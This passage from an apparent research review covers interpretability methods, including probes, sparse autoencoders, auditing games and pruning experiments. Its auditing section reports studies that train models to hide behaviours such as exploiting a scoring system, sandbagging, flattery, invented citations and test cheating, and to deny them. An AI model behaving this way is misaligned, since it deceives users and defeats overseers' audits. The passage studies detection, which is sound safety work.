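Later work showed that the removal procedure itself can cause most of the drop in accuracy. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and compared the original method with mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per label, calculated from the difference between the average state for that label and the average for all the others. For detailed parts of speech, the original method used 765 projections on states with 768 dimensions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which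 was 94.1% before any removal.

| Property | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the properties, the original method lowered accuracy less than random removal did, so the large drops it caused were not evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection passed the control in all three cases, and LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a property, gave similar results. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues put the correct labels back and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered to about 97%. BERT seems to use all three properties at this stage, but much less than the original drops suggested.

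### Learned features against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check a sparse autoencoder against. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) therefore tests whether learned features help with a practical job, training probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe only on those.

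Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average performance. The researchers had expected features to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe built on a few meaningful concepts should overfit less. But features gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression on the raw states did better overall.

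The researchers also used features to find false clues and labelling errors in datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, they write that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline.

A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on types of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Probes on learned features did worse than linear probes on the raw states, which did very well. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The one success it reported was that the feature-based probes quickly revealed false clues in its dataset, and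 removing them improved the linear probes too. Smith and colleagues think they could have found these clues without the features, given more time.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of the post that such experiments test the wrong claim. Even if a sparse autoencoder split a model's states perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise any better than one that uses the whole state. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that developers need to detect harmful intent, and that a method that detects it less well than a linear probe has failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. Marks's objection is sound when features are meant to explain the model, but for an engineer who only wants a detector, the linear probe takes less work and performs better.

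Feature labels also need checking. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a label for each feature from texts that activated it, then used the label to judge whether tokens marked in other texts actually activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, the scores fell to near chance.

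As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, the input alone can account for much of this. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" can be labelled accurately even in a network that has learned nothing. But features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random networks remained tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues take the wider range as a rough sign of abstraction, which the usual scores don't measure.

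### Removing gender from a biased classifier

The best-known success for learned features is SHIFT, which Marks and others published in 2024. They applied it to Bias in Bios, a task in which a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and can use gender as a false clue. A person reviews the learned features that the classifier depends on, picks out those tied to gender, and disables them.

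Marks argues that SHIFT's advantage is that people can remove such a clue, once they know about it, without any labelled data that separates gender from profession. He does not claim that SHIFT is good at discovering the clue. Removing gender with a probe would require such data. Marks knows of only one other technique that doesn't need it, a network designed from the start to make its predictions through a list of named concepts. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack the labels, because a developer willing to put the same effort into collecting data could usually get them.

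Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a much simpler repair, also works well on this task. Marks acknowledges this, says the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that the early successes for learned features, including this one, each came from studying a single example in detail, with baselines of uneven quality. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage on a task where no list of words could capture the false clue.

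### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that examined the model found the behaviour. This does not establish how much internal tools contributed, and Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. People who did not train the model usually have no training data to search. In another 2025 game, investigators with only black-box access could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

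A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that can repeat an investigation any number of times. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained them not to confess. Some learned only by imitating replies that gave nothing away, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. This produced 56 models.

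The agent chatted with a model, used any additional tool it had, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them right, which is a generous standard. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They had a second language model write many varied inputs, such as unfinished texts for the model to continue, and return all the results to the agent. Tools of this kind raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

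Five other tools did use the model's internal states. They included a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's states in words), and steering, which adds a direction to the states to change the model's replies. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
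|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and examples to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and examples to avoid | −3.8 points |

The tools' results varied widely around this average. Steering the model towards honesty made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them. In the most favourable case, the first row of the table, this tool did 11 points worse than chat alone, which succeeded in 40.2% of runs. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%. Sparse autoencoders contributed little to that gain over chat alone, since they helped little on any type of model.

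Tools with internal access did help in individual cases. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that lacked internal access.

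A correct explanation was often not enough for the agent to find the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder surfaced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that agents may make better use of the tools as they become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so AuditBench may understate what internal tools could do for a stronger investigator, but it may also understate the tools they were compared with.

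### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had much better results with an internal method. Their Activation Difference Lens requires both the fine-tuned model and the original. They ran both on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the states in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions:

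$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{texts}} \left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The lens converts this difference into a list of related tokens, and it also adds a multiple of the difference to the model's states while the model writes. One version of Qwen 2.5 7B had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The difference produced the tokens "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added it to the model's states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response mentioned a cat café.

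Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models, against 39% for an agent that had no lens but could send 50 prompts. The figures for detailed descriptions were 30% and 1%. The agent with the lens identified the general purpose for 82% of the models even without sending any prompts.

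The chat-only agent could also question both models and had ten times as many prompts, which makes this comparison fairer to chat. But it lacked the strongest of AuditBench's tools that don't need internal access. The lens also has an advantage over AuditBench's internal tools, because it subtracts the original model's states and so removes most of what the fine-tuning left unchanged.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

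Planted faults may leave clearer traces than natural ones, and Minder and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that they do. All the texts used to plant a false fact concern the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever the input. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's state along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's value. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

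They also mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning documents that planted false facts. Adding one web text for every ten of these documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. A grade of 2 means that the agent identified only the general subject.

Part of the trace may have disappeared because the planted fault had become weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace faded fastest, mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. But this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, whose traces also faded, so it cannot explain the whole result.

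AuditBench's results fit the same explanation. Its internal tools helped only with models trained on documents about a single behaviour, not with those trained on example conversations, where half of the data was ordinary chat. The two sets of models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Easy faults also help methods that don't use a model's internals. AuditBench's best tool without internal access succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but did much worse on those trained on conversations. Planted faults therefore exaggerate what any method can find, and do not always favour internal tools over others. AuditBench's models are also harder to audit than most faulty products in one respect, because developers do not usually train a model to deny its bugs. Smith and colleagues also found natural faults,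 in the form of false clues in their own dataset, although simpler methods might have found them too.

The objection is weaker for a general model fine-tuned on a narrow set of documents, and many companies do fine-tune models this way, much as the researchers did. When Minder and colleagues tried the lens on vision-language models that other developers had adapted to particular fields, the traces were fainter but still partly readable. An engineer with the weights from before and after fine-tuning could reasonably try the lens on such a model, but would have much less reason to expect a result from a chat assistant trained on a broad mixture of data.

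## Pruning experiments on weights, heads and layers

Testing a pruned model shows whether the cut was safe, but a safe cut is only weak evidence that the importance score was faithful. Large networks have spare capacity, so pruning by a score can be harmless even if the score doesn't reflect what the model computes. The informative experiments therefore compare pruning based on an explanation with random pruning, or with pruning based on a number that doesn't depend on the model's output, such as the size of a weight.

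### Attention heads in translation models

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied BERT and an English-to-French translation model. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. They switched off the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) one at a time. The score changed by a statistically significant amount for only eight heads, and for four of those it improved. In most layers, a single head was enough as long as the rest of the model stayed intact. The clearest exception was the last layer of the heads that connect the translation to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

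Removing heads together gave a very different result. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by gradient times input, applied to each head's output, taking absolute values before averaging over texts. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Each head was dispensable only while the others remained, like the two inputs to $\max(a, b)$ in the earlier example, which is why nearly every head had seemed dispensable when removed alone.

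Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in order of the exact change in performance when each was removed alone. This worked less well than the gradient estimate, although it measures the effect of removing one head more accurately. A likely reason is that a head can help with some sentences and hurt others, leaving a net effect close to zero. Michel and colleagues found that dropping the sign of each contribution in the gradient estimate was crucial because it stops these contributions from cancelling out.

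Voita and colleagues removed many more heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, but they also retrained the model. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates. In an English-to-Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. For film subtitles, an easier task, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

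The heads pruned last had recognisable functions. Some put their largest attention weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others linked grammatically related words, and the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common relative position. One head in the first layer tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence. An encoder with only 17 heads left still had heads of all three kinds.

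LRP had given high scores to the same kinds of head in the full model. The trained gates determined which heads were cut without using LRP, so the agreement is independent support for the LRP ranking. However, retraining also changed what the heads did, so the pruned model is not simply the original with its idle parts removed. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar too.

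Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. When they pruned heads from all types of attention, leaving 26 of 144, the pruned model scored 28.90, compared with 29.6 for the full model and 28.41 for the model trained from scratch. Selecting heads from a trained model therefore helped by about half a point, but most of the performance did not depend on it.

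### Neurons scored for the wrong answer

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, tested how much of a general model a single task requires. They used T5-base, fine-tuned on six tasks including judging sentiment and answering yes-or-no questions. They scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the correct answer's probability, summed over the task's examples. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from each layer, without retraining the model.

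Pruning neurons by their gradient-based scores did better than random removal in most cases. Ranking them by the size of their activations, which ignores the output, was hardly better than random. So the gradient contributed something useful, but it is doubtful that the scores explained the model's answers, because when Yang and colleagues computed scores for randomly chosen tokens other than the answer, pruning by those sometimes worked about as well. They suggest that even these gradients contain partial information about the model. A neuron that strongly influences many outputs will score highly whichever token the analyst picks, and it is usually worth keeping.

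The data used to compute the scores did not have to match the task closely either. For QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, scores from a related dataset gave a better pruned decoder than scores from QNLI itself. For sentiment classification, scores from ten labelled examples worked about as well as scores from the full set of 67,000. These results make compression easier, and they fit the view that the scores identify broadly useful neurons more than the particular neurons that produce a task's answers.

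### Relevance against Wanda and magnitude

Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP with scores that do not use the output. Using the web-text calibration data described earlier, they set half of the weights in every row to zero in three Llama models and did not retrain. The table gives mean accuracy (in percent) on seven question-answering benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

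| Score used for pruning | TinyLlama, perplexity | TinyLlama, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | Llama-3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 7.98 | 48.7 | 5.48 | 59.7 | 6.13 | 63.9 |
| Magnitude | 24.42 | 41.4 | 16.13 | 51.3 | 206.82 | 38.8 |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 45.5 | 6.94 | 55.9 | 9.86 | 57.1 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 44.7 | 7.14 | 54.7 | 9.82 | 55.2 |

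Pruning by magnitude left Llama-3-8B close to guessing, which would score about 36% on this mix of questions. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal, because these models cannot lose just any half of their weights. But Wanda selects weights as well as LRP does, or slightly better, although it ignores the later layers. LRP's information about how later layers used each weight did not improve accuracy on any of the three models.

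LRP improved with more data. With 8,192 calibration sequences, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama, better than Wanda's 11.52, but it used 64 times as much text as Wanda and needed a backward pass for every sequence. Wanda's software ran out of memory above 1,024 sequences, so the two methods were not compared at 8,192. With few sequences, LRP's results were unstable, while Wanda's scores hardly changed.

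LRP had a clearer advantage when only one behaviour mattered. Hatefi and colleagues tested a small OPT model on choosing the right name, and could remove more of the model with LRP than with Wanda before it failed at the task. They ranked weights in the way that worked best for each method. LRP scores weights by their relevance to the output, so it should help most when the model needs to preserve only one kind of output.

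They did not test SparseGPT, a method by Frantar and Alistarh that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes Wanda as performing comparably to SparseGPT with much less computation. Their results differed at high sparsity, however, when *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) used both to remove 70% of the weights from seven models, including Qwen3-8B. Perplexity ranged from 47 to 160 with Wanda and from 18 to 108 with SparseGPT, and SparseGPT's was lower on six of the seven models. Some of that advantage probably comes from adjusting the remaining weights, so it is not evidence that SparseGPT ranks weights more accurately.

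*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares the same methods by how well existing sparse autoencoders still work on the pruned model. SparseGPT again did best, followed by Wanda and then magnitude pruning. One score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's real internal states. On Pythia-70M, magnitude pruning lowered this score from 0.926 to 0.642, while the other two methods lowered it only to about 0.88.

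### Scores from ablation and attribution patching

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, scored attention heads by ablation, switching off one at a time and measuring how much the model's error rose on 384 reasoning problems. They converted each head's result into a factor between 1 and 10, multiplied the size of each of the head's weights by that factor, and removed the weights with the lowest products across the whole model. Feed-forward weights received the average factor of the heads in their layer, so the method did not measure their own effect.

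At 10% and 20% sparsity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, this method beat Wanda in nine of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was on science questions, where Llama 3 at 20% sparsity scored 70.8% against 43.9% with Wanda. On Mistral, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other. At 50% sparsity, the method beat Wanda on all three Mistral tasks but did far worse on Llama 3, with a perplexity of 428 against Wanda's 56. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to the crude treatment of feed-forward weights.

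These gains are less reliable than they look. With Wanda, Llama 3 solved 59.5% of the school mathematics problems at 10% sparsity and 72.1% at 20%, even though removing more weights should not help. Mistral's accuracy on science questions fell from 55.2% to about 34% when either method removed 10% of the weights, but it was 52.6% when the ablation scores were used to remove half. The evaluation accepts an answer only if it is on the last line in a fixed format, so some of these swings may come from formatting.

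Wanda also performed unusually badly. Its perplexity on Llama 3 was 56, compared with 9.86 when Hatefi and colleagues pruned the base version of the same model to the same sparsity. The different calibration texts may explain part of this gap. Most importantly, Sheth and colleagues did not test magnitude alone. Their score is magnitude multiplied by a factor for each head, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much the ablations contributed.

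Some methods inspired by circuit research even improve a model by removing parts of it. *Eigenpruning* (Vergara-Browne, Soto and Aizawa, 2024) splits the matrices that produce a model's key vectors into simple components, scores each with a variant of attribution patching, and replaces the effect of the lowest-scoring ones with a constant average. This raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small model, on multiplication problems from 13.75% to 97.5%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues infer that the model already contained a good way to multiply but was not using it.

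The result may have simpler explanations. The test set contained only 80 problems, and the reported accuracy was the best of four pruning levels on that same set. The constants also differed by token position, and every problem had its numbers and symbols in the same positions, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues think was very important to the result. On three ordinary language tasks, removing 1% of the components raised Phi-2's accuracy by 1 to 9 points, but removing 5% reduced it to zero. They did not remove randomly chosen components for comparison, so the gain might not depend on the attribution scores.

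### Removing whole layers

*ShortGPT* (2024) uses the cosine score described earlier to choose which whole layers to remove, and *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same measure to judge a layer's importance. He and colleagues applied the score separately to the attention and feed-forward blocks within each layer. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that they found the attention block changed the state much less than the feed-forward block in many middle and late layers.

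The score correctly predicted that attention layers would be easier to remove. Tropeano and colleagues cite earlier results in which Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, stayed above 60% with up to 12 of its 32 attention layers removed. Removing only four feed-forward layers brought it below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
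|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 70.3% | 69.7% | 53.4% |
| LLaMA | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

Comparing equal numbers of attention and feed-forward layers exaggerates the contrast, because feed-forward layers are much larger. An attention layer in Mistral 7B has about 42 million weights and a feed-forward layer about 176 million, based on the model's published dimensions. Four feed-forward layers contain more weights than 12 attention layers. Removing 12 attention layers shrinks the model by only about 7%, although it also saves the computation and cached states that attention needs for long texts.

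The score may add little to what an engineer could guess from a layer's position. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that deeper layers in Llama 2 changed the state less, except for the last one, which changed it most. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes a rule from Gromov and colleagues that relies on this pattern alone. The engineer drops some layers from the end of the model but keeps the final one. This requires no calibration data or measurement of what any layer does, so it is a natural baseline for any score meant to identify unimportant layers.

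A layer that is redundant for one use of a model may be essential for another, so an engineer who has pruned a chat model can't assume that the same layers can be removed from a search model built from it. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) pruned E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained to turn texts into vectors for search, without retraining it. With 16 attention layers removed, the model found almost nothing on several datasets. With 16 feed-forward layers removed, it still worked moderately well on many of them. It also did better than with eight complete layers removed, even though removing the 16 feed-forward layers took out more weights. This is the reverse of the pattern in text generation, where removing attention layers does less damage than removing feed-forward layers.

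### A task circuit as a standalone model

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2025) reports that deleting everything outside a circuit found by existing automatic methods gives disastrous results. Those methods look for individual connections by overwriting values while the full model runs. They don't produce a smaller model, and they usually make the full one slower.

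García-Carrasco and colleagues instead worked through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first. They replaced each head's output in turn with its average over sample texts and measured how much further the model's predictions moved from the original ones. If the extra change was below a threshold, they permanently replaced the head with that constant average. They ran each test on the already pruned model, so the procedure could detect when a head had become necessary after its backup was removed. They could also prune feed-forward layers this way.

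They chose three tasks whose circuits other researchers had identified by hand. The last column of the table shows what share of the heads in those circuits the pruned model kept.

| Task | Parts pruned | Accuracy | Weights removed | Known heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter of an acronym | Heads | 99.9% | 32.9% | 20.0% |
| Last letter of an acronym | Heads and feed-forward layers | 78.6% | 63.7% | 40.0% |
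| Choosing the right name | Heads | 100% | 28.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right name | Heads and feed-forward layers | 96.5% | 72.3% | 35.7% |
| Completing a later year | Heads | 100% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Completing a later year | Heads and feed-forward layers | 99.8% | 82.8% | 25.0% |

The percentages of weights removed leave out the table of token vectors, which makes up nearly a third of GPT-2 small. With that table included, the largest reduction is about 57%. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that the pruned models also ran faster.

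The pruned models can do the tasks, but they leave out parts that the original model used, so they don't fully explain how it did them. In one run, a model with only two attention heads predicted every acronym correctly, although the known circuit for that task has eight. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that some of the known heads contribute very little and that a constant can replace others. They also found that the pruned models kept very few heads from outside the known circuits.

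The pruned models were evaluated only on these tasks, all of which have fixed-length prompts and one-token answers. Nothing in the procedure protects abilities that the task's examples don't use. A model left with two of its original 144 attention heads has lost almost all of its means of moving information between token positions, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to write ordinary text, or even to handle the same task in an unfamiliar format.

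As a baseline, García-Carrasco and colleagues trained small models from scratch to reproduce the original model's outputs, a technique called distillation. These models scored below 13% on two of the tasks and 78% to 93% on the third. But distillation usually needs far more data than the small sets used here, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison shows that extracting a circuit takes few examples, but not which method would work better with many.

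### What pruning saves on real hardware

Most results on pruning individual weights measure how many weights a model can lose, not how much faster it runs. *MuCRASP* (2026), a study of pruning in models that handle both images and text, excludes SparseGPT and similar methods from its comparison because scattered zeros don't make a model practically faster without specialised hardware. The zeros also save no memory unless the software stores the weights in a special format.

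Removing whole heads makes a model run faster on ordinary hardware, but only modestly. Michel and colleagues removed half of BERT's heads and measured 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but less than 3% more in batches of one or four. BERT could lose only 40% of its heads without noticeable damage, so the speedup from a harmless cut would be smaller.

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, saves memory more easily than pruning. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that loading the largest Llama 2 model at 16 bits per weight takes 130.4 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, it would take about 33 gigabytes. Deleting half of the weights in scattered positions would still leave about 73 gigabytes if the software used one bit per original weight to mark which ones remained. Engineers can also combine pruning with quantization, and *ShortGPT* presents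 its layer removal as compatible with it.

None of these pruning studies describes a model in commercial use, so they provide no evidence that companies rely on explanations to compress deployed models. They also don't show how widely companies use quantization or distillation, but neither method requires an explanation of the model, which is a practical advantage. Even for pruning, Hatefi and colleagues conclude that simple scores such as Wanda are highly effective for general compression, and they recommend LRP for isolating or correcting a particular behaviour.

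## What accuracy fails to show after a model is pruned

Most pruning studies judge the smaller model by accuracy, perplexity and speed. But two models can get the same share of questions right while relying on different words in the input, assigning high confidence to different answers, or responding differently to harmful requests. These differences matter to an engineer who debugs the original model and deploys the pruned one.

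### Faithfulness and confidence after layer removal

Tropeano and colleagues looked for such differences in Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and Qwen-3 4B and 8B, removing up to 16 attention layers from each. Their eight datasets cover multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. For 200 texts per dataset, they scored the prompt's tokens with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of altered texts.

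They measured the faithfulness of these explanations with two scores from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted answer, and $r_k$ the $k$% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = m(x) - m(r_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after deleting the tokens an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else. If a model is 90% sure of an answer, 40% sure without the top tokens and 80% sure with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Tropeano and colleagues averaged each score over cuts at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens.

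They also measured expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. (This sense of calibration is unrelated to the calibration data used in pruning.) They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

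A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time has an error of 0.15.

The table gives results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME) | Comprehensiveness (Kernel SHAP) | Sufficiency (LIME) | Calibration error |
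|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.272 | 0.127 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.128 | 0.349 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 3 | 0.821 | 0.369 | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Llama-2, SST-2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.250 |
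| Llama-2, SST-2 | 5 | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.233 | 0.062 | 0.318 |
| Llama-2, SST-2 | 12 | 0.491 | −0.012 | 0.001 | −0.110 | 0.297 |

Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on BoolQ by only about one point, which was not a statistically significant drop. But it cut the model's LIME comprehensiveness by more than half and more than doubled its calibration error.

Llama-2 scored exactly 49.1% on SST-2 at 15 of the 16 pruning levels, probably because it gave the same answer to every review, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that pruning left the model unharmed. A low calibration error can also mislead. Removing 15 layers lowered Llama-2's accuracy on BoolQ to 68.8%, but its calibration error was 0.018, lower than the intact model's.

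Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, but in only half of the Llama-3 combinations. Pruning also worsened confidence calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Faithfulness rose and fell independently of accuracy in 24 of 30 combinations on sentiment tasks, but in none of the 30 on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that answers of only one or two tokens make the scores more sensitive to noise.

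### Whether the explanations became worse

Both faithfulness scores depend on the model's confidence, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original model is 90% sure of an answer and the pruned one is 60% sure. The explanation picks the same words for both, and deleting them halves each model's confidence. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.45 to 0.30 only because the pruned model was less confident to begin with. Lower confidence also tends to reduce sufficiency, which makes the explanation look better on that score. Llama-2's scores on BoolQ both fell, so lower confidence may account for much of the change. With Kernel SHAP, the drop in comprehensiveness was small and not statistically significant.

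Lower confidence does not explain Llama-3's result on the same dataset. With one layer removed, comprehensiveness fell but sufficiency rose, while accuracy and calibration error hardly changed. The highest-ranked tokens had become less predictive of how the model reacted to deletions. But removing two more layers returned both scores almost to their original values, which would be surprising if the first removal had permanently damaged the model's use of those tokens.

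The deletions themselves may be the cause. Tropeano and colleagues scored the prompt template along with the text, so a deletion could remove words such as "Question" and "Answer" and leave a fragment unlike anything the model normally receives. Two models that behave alike on intact prompts may react differently to such fragments. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) discusses retraining the model on texts with the words removed as a remedy, but points out that the test then no longer concerns the deployed model. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a milder test that blanks out random entries of each token's vector, with a probability set by the token's score. This keeps the input closer to normal text, but the amount of information left in the prompt then depends on the scores, the weakness of erasure tests described earlier.

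Tropeano and colleagues report no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of each change would also have appeared with randomly ranked tokens. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) provides such a control by dividing each faithfulness score by the score of a random baseline, so that any value above 1 is better than random. Tropeano and colleagues' attributions may also be noisy, because they fitted LIME on only three altered copies per input feature, or 150 for a text with 50 features, while Bastings and colleagues used 3,000. Averaging over three random seeds reduces this noise but does not remove it.

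Tropeano and colleagues cite *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) for their choice of scores. It compares several measures based on removing words. A measure that ranks attribution methods well on one model can still be poor at comparing two models with different levels of confidence.

The calibration results are more secure because they don't involve deleting words. They also mean that if a product sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person, its developers should recheck that threshold after pruning, even if accuracy has not changed.

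### Explaining the copy that users meet

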